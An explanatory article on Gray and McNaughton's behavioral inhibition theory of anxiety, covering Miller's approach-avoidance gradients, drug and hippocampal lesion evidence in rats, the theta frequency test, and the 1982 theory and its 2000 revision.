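# Gray and McNaughton's behavioral inhibition system and approach-avoidance conflict

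## What is approach-avoidance conflict?

Approach-avoidance conflict occurs when the same place, object or action both attracts and repels an animal with similar strength. The American psychologist Neal Miller studied it in hungry rats. He trained them to run down a short alley to food, then gave them an electric shock at the food end. On later runs the rats still set out for the food but tended to stop partway.

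The psychologists Jeffrey Gray and Neil McNaughton, his former student, later put this kind of situation at the centre of a theory of anxiety. They propose that mammals have a behavioral inhibition system, based on two connected brain structures, the septum and the hippocampus. This system detects conflict between goals, stops what the animal is doing and makes it gather information before it continues. Any agent with several goals, whether an animal or a computer program, needs a signal for when to stop and check, and in this theory the signal is conflict between goals.

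A "goal" here means a stimulus together with the tendency to act toward it or away from it. Miller's rat therefore has two goals at the same end of the alley, food to reach and shock to avoid. Goal conflict is the broader term for any two or more incompatible goals that are active at once at similar strength, so it also includes a choice between two equally good foods in opposite directions. Approach-avoidance conflict is the main case, and most of the evidence concerns it.

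### Miller's two gradients

Miller's experiments suggested that the rat has two separate tendencies, to approach and to avoid, rather than a single net desire to move forward that turns negative when the alley becomes dangerous. Coons (2014), a former student of Miller's, recounts in the memoir *Neal E. Miller* that the rats stopped farther from the food when the shock had been stronger. Miller's explanation, published in 1944, was that both tendencies grow stronger as the animal gets nearer, but avoidance grows faster. Plotted against distance from the food, they form an approach gradient and a steeper avoidance gradient, and the rat stops where the two cross.

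An example in invented units shows how this works. Let *x* be the rat's distance from the food in centimetres:

- approach = 100 − 0.2*x*
- avoidance = 140 − 0.6*x*

The two tendencies are equal when 0.4*x* = 40, so at 100 cm each has a strength of 80. At 150 cm approach is 70 and avoidance is 50, so the rat walks on. At 50 cm approach is 90 and avoidance is 110, so it backs away. From either side, the stronger tendency returns the rat to the 100 cm mark, where it wavers.

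This result depends on avoidance being the steeper line. If the two lines were swapped, they would still cross at 100 cm, but the rat would not linger there. At 150 cm avoidance would be stronger and the rat would retreat to the start, while at 50 cm approach would be stronger and it would run to the food. Rats would rarely hesitate halfway, because a move in either direction from the crossing would lead them further the same way.

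Changes in hunger, in the shock or in the animal's chemistry raise or lower one of the lines:

| Change | Approach | Avoidance | Crossing | Strength of each tendency there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 − 0.2*x* | 140 − 0.6*x* | 100 cm | 80 |
| Stronger shock | 100 − 0.2*x* | 150 − 0.6*x* | 125 cm | 75 |
| Hungrier rat | 110 − 0.2*x* | 140 − 0.6*x* | 75 cm | 95 |
| Drug that lowers avoidance | 100 − 0.2*x* | 120 − 0.6*x* | 50 cm | 90 |

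In the last row, the drug weakens avoidance at every point in the alley, yet the rat stops where avoidance is stronger than it was at the old stopping point, 90 against 80, because it has gone closer to the danger. Coons notes that Miller's diagrams imply more anxiety at the new crossing, and calls this a seeming paradox that accords with Freud. The rat reaches the food only if the drug lowers avoidance by at least 40 units.

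Real gradients can be curved. *Approach-Avoidance Conflict*, a study of 16 male rats on a 20-foot runway with sugar solution at the end, measured running speed over successive stretches and found an approach gradient with both linear and curved components. Speed is only an indirect measure of a tendency, and the experiment did not produce numbers for the equations above. But the argument still holds for curved gradients, provided that avoidance is steeper than approach where the two meet.

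Miller also gave rats sodium amobarbital, a barbiturate that physicians of the time often prescribed for anxiety. It changed both where the rats stopped and what they did there. McNaughton (2011), in *Fear, anxiety and their disorders*, a history of the theory he helped develop, stresses that the drug shifted the balance between approach and avoidance without abolishing either. He takes this as early evidence of a distinct system for conflict. This evidence is weak on its own, because the table shows that a drug could move the stopping place simply by lowering avoidance.

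### What animals do at the crossing

Rats at the crossing both stand still and shuffle back and forth, as one would expect if conflict were only a balance of two tendencies. The British ethologist Robert Hinde, who described Miller's alley in his 1966 textbook *Animal Behaviour*, observed that the rat may set out, falter and double back, then move to and fro around a spot short of the food. It may also pause there to groom itself or wash its paws, which neither hunger nor fear of shock gives it a reason to do.

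Ethologists call such acts, which have no apparent function in the situation, displacement behaviors. Hinde treated them as one of several outcomes of conflict. *Toward an architecture of attachment disorganization* (Solomon, Duschinsky and colleagues, 2017) describes these outcomes in its account of his influence on the study of infants. An animal may express its two tendencies one after the other, as a male chaffinch does when he mates with the female and then flees from her. It may also compromise between them. A Canada goose that is both aggressive and afraid makes a threat display, whereas aggression alone would usually lead to attack and fear alone to flight. A threatened rhesus monkey may jerk back and forth on the spot without completing either movement, and some animals freeze.

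McNaughton argues that a balance between approach and avoidance could explain dithering, but that grooming suggests an additional system because the conflict state is producing behavior of its own. This system would also alter the balance between approach and avoidance. The idea of a behavioral inhibition system starts from this inference.

The inference is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't require it. Solomon and colleagues also report another of Hinde's observations, that a turkey caught between fighting and fleeing will drink if there is water nearby and feed if there is food. That fits a simpler account, in which the two strong tendencies cancel each other and a weaker, everyday activity takes over, with the surroundings determining which one. This account doesn't need a third system to produce grooming or drinking. Stress is another possible source. *Appeasement function of displacement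 behaviours*, a study of dogs facing threatening and neutral people, describes acts such as scratching and yawning as indicators of motivational conflict and also as a potential by-product of the body's stress response. Displacement behavior shows that a count of steps forward and back is incomplete, but it doesn't establish what is missing.

Back-and-forth movement has proved a more useful measure than run time. A rat may run slowly because it is afraid or because it is indifferent to what lies at the end. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* therefore describes run time as the combined result of approach and avoidance. Turning around partway is better evidence that both tendencies are active.

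Eid, Pullmann and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Heritability of Aversive Learning Influences on Cocaine-Seeking and Punishment Resistance*, counted these turns in an alley without shock. In their experiment, 48 rats ran along a 170 cm corridor to a box where they received cocaine. The drug is rewarding at first and unpleasant some 15 to 30 minutes later, so the box comes to both attract and repel the rats. Before the cocaine trials, every rat had to reach the box in under a minute on two consecutive runs. Over seven trials with cocaine, the runs took longer, with a median of 256 seconds across the last four, while control rats that received salt water did not slow down in this way. The slower rats also reversed direction more often. Some correlation is inevitable because turning back delays a rat's arrival, but the rats' general level of exploratory movement did not account for the slow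 runs.

Drugs can reduce the retreats too. In *Anxiolytic effects of nicotine in a rodent test of approach–avoidance conflict*, nicotine doses of 0.06 and 0.075 milligrams per kilogram reduced the number of times rats turned back on a runway, but lower doses did not. The 0.06 dose did not change the rats' general movement, so increased activity is unlikely to explain the drop in retreats at that dose.

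### Conflict between known outcomes

The rat in Miller's experiment has already experienced both the food and the shock. McNaughton argues that it stops in the alley because its drives to approach the food and avoid the shock are balanced, not because it is unsure what will happen. Conflict therefore does not require uncertainty, although uncertainty often helps cause it. How the two relate is disputed within the theory.

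*Characterizing Different Strategies for Resolving Approach-Avoidance Conflict* describes a later experiment that left less room for uncertainty about what would happen next than shocking rats on only some runs. Its 69 male rats first spent ten days learning that a tone signalled shock, which they could avoid by staying on a platform, and then three days learning that a light signalled sugar, which they could get by pressing a lever. The experimenters then presented the tone and light together for 30 seconds at a time over 16 days of training. The rats had already learned what each signal meant, and repetition made the combination familiar too, but they still had to divide their time between the lever and the platform.

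*Preclinical and clinical evidence on the approach-avoidance conflict evaluation* (Rusconi, Rossetti and colleagues, 2022) reviews several other common tests that combine attraction and threat. The elevated plus maze is a raised cross with two walled arms and two open ones. Rodents prefer the walled arms, but a drive to explore draws them onto the open ones for short periods. The unfamiliar place both attracts and threatens the animal, which has not been taught what to expect in the open arms. In the Vogel test, a thirsty animal learns to drink from a spout and then begins to receive a mild shock after every few licks. This resembles Miller's experiment, except that the animal's conflict is about an action, drinking, instead of a place, so distance plays no role.

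Definitions of the conflict differ on the same point. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* defines it as arising when a stimulus has the potential for both aversive and rewarding consequences. The word "potential" includes cases where the animal does not yet know what the consequences will be. The definition at the start of this section requires only that attraction and repulsion be present together and close in strength, whatever their source.

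### Passive and active avoidance

Whether a separate system handles conflict depends largely on a distinction between two ways of avoiding harm. In active avoidance, the animal must do something to prevent the harm. Solomon (1964) gives the example of a rat that has five seconds after the gate of its start box goes up to reach the far end of an alley before the experimenter turns on the shock. The rat usually learns to run fast enough to avoid the shock entirely. Only this specific response is safe, and any other behavior leads to the shock.

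In passive avoidance, by contrast, one particular response brings harm, and the animal stays safe by withholding it. Miller's rat avoids passively when it stops short of the food, and so does the thirsty animal that leaves the spout alone. An experimenter testing passive avoidance needs a lure, because an animal with no wish to enter a place will stay out whether or not it has learned anything. Passive avoidance therefore tends to involve conflict. Solomon's running rat faces much less conflict, because the start box is dangerous and nothing attractive keeps it there.

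This gives a way to separate the two explanations of Miller's drug result. If amobarbital only weakened avoidance, it should also make rats slower to run from a coming shock. McNaughton, summarizing a large body of experiments, reports that anxiolytics (drugs that relieve anxiety, including barbiturates and benzodiazepines) impair passive avoidance but leave simple active avoidance unchanged. That pattern is hard to explain with a single avoidance line that moves up and down. We would expect it if the drugs act on a system that restrains approach when approach is dangerous. Gray used the drugs as markers to find that system in the brain.

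The search led to the septo-hippocampal system, made up of the hippocampus, the septum and structures closely connected with them. The hippocampus is a long, curved structure on the inner side of each temporal lobe, best known for its role in memory and navigation. The septum lies near the midline of the brain and sets the rhythm of much of the hippocampus's electrical activity. McNaughton reports that damage to the hippocampus affects behavior much as anxiolytics do, impairing passive avoidance but sparing simple active avoidance.

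The septum sets the pace of the theta rhythm, a regular, slow wave of roughly 4 to 12 cycles a second that arises when hippocampal neurons fire in rhythmic bursts. According to McNaughton, anxiolytics lower its frequency, but depressant drugs that do not relieve anxiety leave it unchanged, so the theory uses theta to link anxiolytics to the hippocampus. Theta also occurs without conflict, however, because it is the main electrical pattern in a rat's hippocampus during any voluntary movement, such as running down a safe alley to food.

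## How did Gray arrive at the behavioral inhibition system, and why was it revised?

Gray began with amobarbital, the barbiturate that Miller had given to his rats. In papers from 1967 and 1970, he asked which behaviors the drug changed and which it didn't, assuming that the changed ones depended on a common brain system. He concluded, in a passage McNaughton quotes, that a single physiological system carries the effects of both punishment and missing reward, and that barbiturates weaken this system but reduce the effects of punishment only in passive avoidance. Gray also saw a "remarkable similarity" between rats on amobarbital and rats with a damaged hippocampus. His evidence came from one drug and a handful of behaviors, and much of the later work tested whether the pattern held for other drugs and behaviors.

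### From drug effects to a system

Missing an expected reward can change an animal's behavior, even though an empty food cup does it no harm. *The behavioural profile of anxiolytic drugs*, an appendix to Gray and McNaughton's 2000 book, describes a 1952 experiment in which Amsel and Roussel ran rats through two alleys in a row. The goal box of the first alley was also the start box of the second. Food was always at the end of the second alley but only sometimes in the first box. The rats ran the second alley faster after finding the first box empty than after finding food there. In a later experiment, rats that sometimes found food in the first box also ran faster after finding it empty than rats that never found food there, so the extra speed comes from a disappointed expectation and not just from the absence of food.

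Anxiolytics leave this burst of speed unchanged and have little effect on the flinch or jump at an electric shock, but they change what the animal does next. A normal rat gradually stops responding once food no longer comes, while a rat on an anxiolytic keeps responding for longer. The drugged rat also holds back less from a response that brings a shock. Gray took the parallel as evidence that punishment and disappointment act through one inhibitory system, and he called this the "fear = frustration" hypothesis.

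The effect of anxiolytics is restricted to passive avoidance, which rules out several simpler accounts. Anxiolytics do not raise the current at which a rat flinches, as a painkiller would, and alcohol may even lower it. They also have no consistent effect on how fast rats approach a reliable reward, whereas a drug that damaged learning, movement or the desire for food would slow them. Rats given barbiturates or benzodiazepines show normal active avoidance, which counts against a general loss of fear.

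Appetite is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Benzodiazepines make animals eat larger meals and drink more water, apparently by making the taste more pleasant. Cooper (1991), as reported in the appendix, argued that this compromises the Vogel test, in which drinking is punished with shock. Benzodiazepines increase drinking by a similar amount in animals that receive no shock, so a drugged rat may return to the spout because it likes the water more, not because it is less anxious. One such test proves little, and the argument for a special system has to rest on the pattern of results across many tests with different weaknesses.

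Gray also had to explain why an animal reacts differently to a warning of pain than to pain itself. *J.A. Gray's Reinforcement Sensitivity Theory (RST) of Personality* (Pickering and Corr, 2008) sets out his reasoning. Pain makes an animal cry out and move about, whereas a signal of pain makes it go quiet and still. If learning simply made the signal a substitute for the pain, the animal should react to both in a similar way. Gray concluded that learning can make a neutral signal threatening, but an innate mechanism produces the state that follows. He named this mechanism the behavioral inhibition system (BIS).

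Gray's approach risks circularity, because he identified anxiety by what anxiolytics change, and an anxiolytic is a drug that relieves anxiety. Gray and McNaughton partly avoid this by choosing the drugs on human evidence. They recommend calling a compound anxiolytic only after it has relieved generalized anxiety in more than one double-blind, placebo-controlled trial. The drug's effect on a rat in an alley is then a separate finding, which could have come out differently. Pickering and Corr add that newer anxiolytics, with a different chemical action, had the same behavioral effects as the older ones. The method still cannot detect a kind of anxiety that these drugs do not relieve. According to McNaughton, Gray recognized in 1982 that obsessional anxiety might be of this kind.

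### Matching the drugs to the lesions

By 2000, Gray and McNaughton had two families of drugs to compare. Alcohol, barbiturates and benzodiazepines act on receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Buspirone and similar drugs act on the 5-HT1A serotonin receptor, and they do not relax muscles, prevent seizures or cause addiction as the older drugs do. Gray and McNaughton therefore counted only the effects that both families share, reasoning that a shared effect is unlikely to be a side effect. They sometimes used results from one family alone when researchers had not tested the other.

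They analyzed brain damage in a similar way. *Behavioural effects of large septo-hippocampal lesions*, another appendix to the 2000 book, compares damage to the hippocampus with damage to the septum. Either lesion can also destroy nerve fibers that pass through the area, so the effects they share are a better guide to the system than the effects of either lesion alone. Gray and McNaughton leave effects that differ out of the common pattern. For example, septal lesions make rats fight more when they receive a shock, while hippocampal lesions usually make them less aggressive.

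The full comparison covers 16 tasks. The eight below come from the version that McNaughton adapted from the 2000 book.

| Task | What the animal has to do | Anxiolytics | Hippocampal lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded running | Run to food that is there every time | No change | No change |
| Simultaneous discrimination | Choose between two stimuli that appear together | No change | No change |
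| Simple active avoidance | Leave a place that is always dangerous | No change | No change |
| Two-way active avoidance | Run back to a place where it has had shocks before | Better | Better |
| Extinction | Stop responding when food no longer comes | Responds for longer | Responds for longer |
| Passive avoidance | Withhold a response that brings harm | Worse | Worse |
| Reward for low rates of response | Wait before responding again | Worse | Worse |
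| Water maze | Swim to a platform hidden under the surface | Worse | Worse |

Drugs and lesions impair tasks in which the animal has to hold back something it is inclined to do, but not tasks in which one response is clearly right and little competes with it. With either, a rat that gets food only by waiting will press the lever too soon, and a rat whose lever no longer delivers food will keep pressing it.

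Two-way active avoidance is the most informative row because the drugs and lesions improve performance. The rat moves between two compartments that become dangerous in turn, so to avoid the next shock it has to run into the compartment where it received an earlier one. Normal rats hesitate to go back there, but drugged rats and rats with lesions hesitate less and so avoid more shocks. Weaker passive avoidance would produce this improvement, whereas weaker fear or a poorer memory for shock would not obviously do so.

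The water maze fits the theory less easily. The animal faces no conflict between food and shock, and the usual interpretation is that the hippocampus supports memory for places. Gray and McNaughton reply that the animal still has to suppress wrong responses that compete with the right one, so conflict need not involve anything harmful, which broadens the theory considerably. A rat may swim to the wrong spot because it failed to suppress an old habit or because it doesn't know where the platform is, and the table alone doesn't show which.

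The experimental results are also less consistent than the table implies. In around a third of the studies of simultaneous discrimination, hippocampal lesions did impair performance. In most of those cases, Gray and McNaughton point to a special feature, such as an initial preference for the wrong stimulus or earlier training on a different rule, which would create unintended conflict. The drug results have exceptions too. Drugs that act on 5-HT1A receptors impaired simple active avoidance of shock in one set of experiments, although imipramine, an antidepressant that also relieves anxiety, did not. In another experiment, neither a benzodiazepine nor a 5-HT1A drug reduced rats' tendency to escape from the open arm of a raised maze, so the impairment may depend on the use of shock.

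In 1994 the neuroscientist Howard Eichenbaum and his colleagues objected to settling a question by counting which result most studies support, a practice they called "psychoarithmetic". They argued that even a single good counterexample needs an explanation. Gray and McNaughton agree with the principle but deny that they broke it, since they sorted the studies by procedure and looked for what set the exceptions apart. This defense is fair but limited, because finding hidden conflict after a lesion has had an effect is easier than predicting the effect beforehand. Gray and McNaughton also concede in the appendix that very few experiments had compared drugs and lesions directly. Most of the results came from different laboratories with different procedures. Giving anxiolytics to animals that already have lesions would be a stronger test.

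### The theta test

Even if a drug and a lesion affect behavior similarly, the drug may not act on the hippocampus. In 1970, Gray and Ball tried to show that it does by recording the hippocampal theta rhythm. They found that amobarbital changed how easily stimulation of the septum could drive the rhythm. McNaughton reports that this change left a substantial part of the similarity between drug and lesion effects unexplained.

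For his doctorate, McNaughton measured the frequency of theta. In work published in 1978, he and Sedgwick triggered theta in rats by electrically stimulating the brainstem, then compared its frequency under different drugs. Amobarbital and several benzodiazepines slowed it, but chlorpromazine and haloperidol, which depress activity without relieving anxiety in the same way, did not.

His laboratory later extended the test to chemically quite different drugs. Alcohol, buspirone, imipramine and fluoxetine all lowered the frequency. Drugs that block acetylcholine, serotonin, dopamine or noradrenaline, and have no anxiolytic action, did not lower it. McNaughton said in 2011 that the test had produced no false positives or false negatives and had correctly predicted the effects of three new classes of drug.

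The chemical variety of the drugs matters more than their number. Barbiturates and buspirone act on different receptors and share few side effects, so their common effect on theta is unlikely to be specific to one receptor. But most of the evidence comes from McNaughton's own laboratory, and even if slowed theta reliably marks drugs that relieve anxiety, it may not cause the relief. A drug could slow theta in the hippocampus and relieve anxiety by acting elsewhere. The test makes the hippocampus a strong candidate for the site of action, especially alongside the lesion results, but doesn't prove it.

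### The theory of 1982

Gray brought these strands together in his book *The Neuropsychology of Anxiety* and summarized it in *Précis of The neuropsychology of anxiety* (1982). In this version, signals of punishment, signals of nonreward and novel stimuli activate the BIS, which then stops what the animal is doing and raises its arousal and its attention to the surroundings. Anxiety is the activity of this system, and anxiolytics reduce it.

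Gray proposed that the septo-hippocampal system and connected regions work as a comparator, which checks what happens against what past experience predicts. The comparator activates the outputs of the BIS under either of two conditions:

- what happens does not match the prediction
- the predicted event is aversive

A rat that finds an empty food cup meets the first condition, as does a rat that comes upon an unfamiliar object, because it had no prediction that matches the object. A rat that hears a tone it has learned to connect with shock meets the second, even if everything is going as predicted. While events match predictions and nothing unpleasant lies ahead, the system keeps checking but doesn't interfere.

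Two other systems completed the theory. The fight-flight system responded to pain and other innately aversive events with rage or panic. The behavioral approach system, or BAS, responded to signals of reward and also to signs that an expected punishment would not come. This let Gray explain why anxiolytics do not impair active avoidance. Once a rat has learned to run from a shock, the BAS can drive the rat toward safety much as it would toward food.

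The same tone warning of punishment can make a rat freeze, run for an exit or creep very cautiously toward food. The 1982 theory treated the tone as an input to the BIS in every case, although anxiolytics alter only some of these responses.

### What the critics raised

More than 20 commentaries appeared with Gray's article. He replied in the same issue and returned to the discussion in *From angst to information processing* (1984). The commentaries' titles, which *Open Peer Commentary* (2010) lists in the journal's online edition, show a wide range of questions. Three bear directly on whether the theory had found a system for anxiety.

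Robinson and Therrien asked whether hippocampal theta is relevant to the neuropsychology of anxiety, a reasonable question because theta also accompanies ordinary movement. Later drug tests address this objection better than the evidence available in 1982. They measure the frequency of theta, and they distinguish anxiolytics from other drugs even when an experimenter triggers the rhythm artificially. However, they do not show that theta is a direct measure of anxiety.

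The most serious alternative to Gray and McNaughton's account is still the one Rawlins raised, which links anxiety to memory. In 1985 he showed that much of the variation in the effects of hippocampal lesions depends on how much a task requires the animal to hold information over time. Gray and McNaughton accept in the 2000 appendix that their predictions overlap extensively with his, but they argue that the decisive factor is conflict, which often rises with the demand on memory. For instance, a rat that has to remember which arm of a maze it visited last also has to resist going back there.

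Separating the two explanations requires a sign of conflict that does not depend on whether the animal chooses correctly. Hu and Amsel (1995; see appendix) counted how often rats moved their heads from one stimulus to the other before choosing the brighter or the darker one. Normal rats did this often while learning and much less once they had mastered the task. Rats with hippocampal lesions rarely did it, even at the start, and they also chose less accurately. This suggests that the lesion reduces checking before a difficult choice. However, a rat with a poor memory might also check less because it has less to compare, so the result favors the conflict account without ruling out the memory account.

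Experiments with odors show how much depends on such details. Hippocampal lesions usually spare simultaneous discrimination and impair successive discrimination, in which the stimuli appear one at a time. With odors, the pattern reverses. Gray and McNaughton suggest that in the simultaneous task a rat has to sniff at one port and hold back its response while it samples the other, which creates conflict. They cite evidence that normal rats compared the two ports before deciding and that rats with lesions did not. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after the result was known.

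The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp asked in the title of a paper whether panic and fear should both be called anxiety. Gray and McNaughton later distinguished sharply between fear and anxiety because of research on how rats respond to cats.

### A cat, and a place where a cat might be

Robert and Caroline Blanchard studied rats in a habitat they called a visible burrow system, where they could watch the animals' everyday behavior and then see how a cat disrupted it. They argued that an animal in a small test chamber has too few choices to reveal what its behavior is for. In the burrow, a rat could flee, hide, keep watch or return to its ordinary activities.

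When the rats could see a cat, they fled, froze or, at very close range, attacked defensively. When a cat was only potentially present, they turned to risk assessment, approaching cautiously and gathering information before they resumed what they had been doing.

Drugs affected the two sets of behavior differently. In a battery of tests with an immediate threat, benzodiazepines, buspirone, the related drug gepirone and low doses of alcohol did not change avoidance, flight or freezing. In a second battery, with a potential threat, benzodiazepines, 5-HT1A drugs, imipramine and alcohol reduced the measures of anxiety. Drugs that relieve panic, by contrast, shortened the distance at which mice fled from an approaching predator.

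The separation was not perfect. Benzodiazepines also reduced threat displays toward a predator that was present, 5-HT1A drugs reduced both displays and attacks, and low doses of alcohol increased them. Gray and McNaughton suspect these were side effects, because they differed between drugs. The result was clearer for flight and freezing, which every anxiolytic in the battery left unchanged. Pickering and Corr mention a parallel in people, whose phobias also do not respond to anxiolytics.

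The difference between the two situations is open to argument. Uncertainty seems the obvious difference, because a rat that can see a cat knows where the danger is, while a rat in a place where a cat might be does not. In 1994 the Brazilian neuroscientist Frederico Graeff built this idea into a scheme that arranged defensive behavior by how near the threat was, with fight or flight at close range, freezing or escape farther away, and anxious risk assessment when the predator's presence was uncertain.

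McNaughton objects that Miller's rats hesitated without any such uncertainty. He adds that the Blanchards found a range of distances within anxiety as well as within fear. Anxiety therefore can't be just the far end of a single scale.

He and Gray instead distinguished fear from anxiety by the direction of movement. Fear consists of reactions that evolved to take an animal away from danger, and anxiety of those that evolved to let it approach danger. A rat that flees a cat is afraid, while a rat that needs to cross a place where a cat might be is anxious, because it has reasons both to go there and to stay away. The burrow experiments alone do not distinguish this reading from the Blanchards', because uncertainty and conflict rose together when the cat was out of sight, so the argument depends heavily on Miller's alley experiments.

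### The revision of 2000

The second edition of *The Neuropsychology of Anxiety*, which Gray wrote with McNaughton, changed the roles of the three systems. The fight-flight system became the fight-flight-freeze system, or FFFS, and became responsible for all pure avoidance, whether the fear was learned or innate. The BIS now responds to goal conflict. Pickering and Corr describe the old and new versions as follows.

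| System | 1982 theory | 2000 revision |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Responds to signals of punishment and nonreward, to extreme novelty, to intense stimuli and to innate threats such as snakes. Its emotion is anxiety. | Responds to conflict between goals. It stops the competing responses, starts risk assessment and searches memory and the surroundings for a way out. Its emotion is anxiety. |
| Fight-flight system (1982), FFFS (2000) | Responds to pain and other innately aversive events. Its emotions are rage and panic. | Responds to aversive stimuli of every kind. It drives escape and avoidance, and its emotion is fear. |
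| BAS | Responds to signals of reward and of relief from punishment. | Responds to rewarding stimuli of every kind. |

The tone that signals shock shows the change most clearly. If the rat has a clear exit and no reason to stay, the tone activates the BIS in the 1982 theory, but the revised theory attributes the whole response to the FFFS. If the tone sounds while the rat is reaching for food, the FFFS drives it to retreat while the BAS drives it to approach, and this conflict activates the BIS. Anxiolytics should change behavior only in the second case, as they do in the comparison of passive and active avoidance.

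The revised theory still covers missing reward, but explains its effects through conflict. The absence of an expected reward acts on the animal as a punishment. When a lever stops delivering food, the rat is therefore drawn to it because it used to deliver food, and repelled because the food no longer comes. The theory explains the original observation that drugged rats keep pressing as another effect of weakened conflict processing.

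The revised theory also predicts that two equally good foods in opposite directions can activate the BIS. They should leave the 1982 BIS inactive because they involve no punishment, disappointment or novelty. Two dangers on opposite sides can also activate the revised BIS. Most of the classic experiments pair reward with punishment and therefore fit both versions, so cases of conflict without threat are a better test of the change. Novelty is no longer a direct trigger in the revised theory, although it can still attract and repel an animal at once.

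Research on other parts of the brain also challenged the older theory. Gray had tried to keep fear and anxiety each within one place or one uniform system, but Judith Rapoport's 1989 work on obsession did not fit this approach. In a trial that switched patients between two closely related drugs, clomipramine reduced obsessional symptoms. The symptoms returned in patients who moved from clomipramine to desipramine, and patients who moved the other way improved. McNaughton takes this as a sign that obsession has its own neural basis, which Rapoport linked to the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each hemisphere.

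Joseph LeDoux challenged the theory more directly in 1994. He placed the main control of both fear and anxiety in the amygdala, a small structure in front of the hippocampus, and proposed that the role of the hippocampus was to recognize complex surroundings. McNaughton objects that this account appears to ignore the evidence linking anti-anxiety drugs to the hippocampus. But he and Gray also gave the amygdala a substantial role, and the revised theory no longer attributes anxiety to the septo-hippocampal system alone.

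### Two dimensions of defense

McNaughton and Philip Corr, a psychologist who had pressed him on the theory's account of personality, completed the rearrangement in 2004. They described defense along two dimensions. Defensive direction is either away from danger or toward it, and defensive distance is how close the threat seems to the animal. At the same physical distance, a more dangerous cat seems nearer, and a more sensitive animal perceives any given cat as nearer than a less sensitive one does.

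The 2000 version treated the two directions unevenly. McNaughton and Corr gave each its own series of brain structures, from ancient regions that handle immediate threats to areas of the cortex that handle remote ones. At the lowest level, the periaqueductal gray in the midbrain produces panicky escape or freezing on the fear side and defensive quiescence, a different kind of stillness, on the anxiety side. Higher on the anxiety side, the hypothalamus contributes risk assessment, and the septo-hippocampal system contributes the cognitive part of anxiety and strengthens aversion to the threat. Anxiolytics do not affect the fear side and act most strongly on the middle levels of the anxiety side.

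Distance from a threat affects both which behavior appears and how strong it is. Pickering and Corr give the example of two people facing the same threat. One panics and stops moving, while the other perceives the threat as farther away and moves more to avoid it. A researcher who only counted movements would rank their fear incorrectly. Similarly, if an anxiolytic makes a threat seem more distant, it may turn risk assessment into ordinary activity in one animal and complete immobility into risk assessment in another.

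This flexibility explains results that a single scale of anxiety cannot, but it makes the model harder to test. An experimenter who doesn't know an animal's starting distance can fit almost any change in behavior to the model after the fact. A fair test needs several levels of threat and a prediction of the behavior at each. McNaughton himself called the model incomplete in 2011 and pointed out that it represented much of the prefrontal cortex as a single box. The third edition of McNaughton and Gray's *The Neuropsychology of Anxiety* (2024) adds a chapter intended to combine the frontal and hippocampal accounts of anxiety.

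## How does the system detect conflict, halt behavior and settle it?

The comparator in Gray's 1982 theory checked events against predictions. In the 2000 edition, McNaughton and Gray replaced it with a loop between the hippocampus and the brain areas that encode the animal's goals. These areas send copies of the active goals to the hippocampus. When two incompatible goals are active at similar strength, the hippocampus sends back a signal that gives more weight to whatever is harmful about them. The loop repeats until one goal is clearly stronger. If this doesn't settle the conflict, the animal starts to look for information.

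### What reaches the hippocampus

In the 1982 version, the hippocampus dealt with stimuli, memories, responses, motor programs and plans. The revision treats all of these inputs as goals in Hinde's sense. Hinde pointed out that rats can still run a maze without errors after an operation on the spinal cord or cerebellum has disturbed their coordination. They do this with new movements, so they can't have learned just a fixed series of movements.

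Neurons can carry both parts of a goal, the stimulus and the tendency to act on it, before the animal moves. *The prefrontal cortex and cingulate cortex*, an appendix to the 2000 book, describes an experiment in which a monkey saw a target appear on a screen and then disappear. The monkey had to keep looking at the center during a delay, then look at where the target had been. Some neurons in its prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fired throughout the delay and fired faster when it was time to move its eyes. Their activity was both a memory of the target's location and part of a command to look there, which fits the theory's definition of a goal quite well.

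While one goal dominates, the hippocampus receives the copy but sends nothing back. McNaughton and Gray call this "just checking" mode, and a rat running down a safe alley to food would be in it. When a second, incompatible goal becomes active, the summed input passes a threshold and the hippocampus produces output, which they call "control" mode. The hippocampus combines its inputs the same way in both modes, but only in control mode is the result large enough to produce output.

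This arrangement offers an answer to the old objection that theta also occurs without conflict. Shadli, Russell and colleagues, in *Frontal localisation of a theory-based anxiety disorder biomarker*, explain that the hippocampus can generate theta while merely checking for conflict, but sends out theta-paced signals only when it detects conflict. To show that an animal is in conflict, a researcher would therefore have to record theta inside the hippocampus and also show that the rhythm was affecting the areas that encode the goals.

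### Why the hippocampus doesn't need the details

The hippocampus needs to detect only that several goals are competing, not what they are. Its output goes back to the areas that caused the conflict. Those areas already encode the food, the shock or the lever, so the hippocampus can send one general signal whose effect depends on the areas that receive it. Similarly, the chair of a meeting can notice that two people are talking at once, and ask both to list the drawbacks of their proposals, without understanding either proposal.

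A single mechanism can therefore handle every kind of goal conflict, including a choice between two equally good options. In McNaughton and Gray's example, two levers attract a rat equally. Both goals belong to the same response system, but the rat can't press both levers at once.

A signal about harm could settle a choice between two rewarding levers because each has some drawbacks, such as a longer walk or a recent press that brought no food. If the signal gives these drawbacks more weight, the animal should favor the lever with fewer of them.

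The same idea underlies McNaughton and Gray's account of memory, in which the hippocampus weakens wrong answers instead of strengthening the right one. They cite evidence that patients with hippocampal damage often make errors that would have been correct under slightly different circumstances. A failure to suppress competing answers would produce that pattern, but simple forgetting would not. The account also makes a testable prediction that hippocampal damage should impair performance only on tasks where healthy subjects overcome interference from competing answers.

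Some conflicts fall outside the theory because they are between movements rather than goals. Someone who traces a shape while watching their hand in a mirror has to resist the usual direction of movement, but has only one goal, to follow the line. McNaughton and Gray do not expect the septo-hippocampal system to resolve this kind of conflict.

The claim that the hippocampus does not need the details is open to challenge. *Hippocampal damage disrupts the latent decision-making processes underlying approach-avoidance conflict processing* reports that people with such damage had a stronger general bias toward approach, which broadly fits an inhibition account. But the study also tentatively suggests that the hippocampus itself represents possible bad outcomes. If it does, it stores some of the content that McNaughton and Gray assign to other areas, and damage could interfere with detecting the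 conflict as well as resolving it.

### Arousal and choice

In 1969, Gray and Smith proposed a rule for how approach and avoidance combine. McNaughton and Corr (2014), in *Approach, avoidance, and their conflict*, still use it. The two tendencies add to set the animal's arousal and subtract to set its choice:

- arousal = approach + avoidance
- net tendency = approach − avoidance

A rat with an approach tendency of 8 and an avoidance tendency of 7.5, in arbitrary units, would have a net tendency of 0.5 and an arousal of 15.5. It would be only slightly inclined to go forward, but agitated. A rat with an approach tendency of 0.5 and no avoidance would have the same net tendency but hardly any arousal, and would be nearly indifferent. Net tendency alone therefore can't distinguish the two rats.

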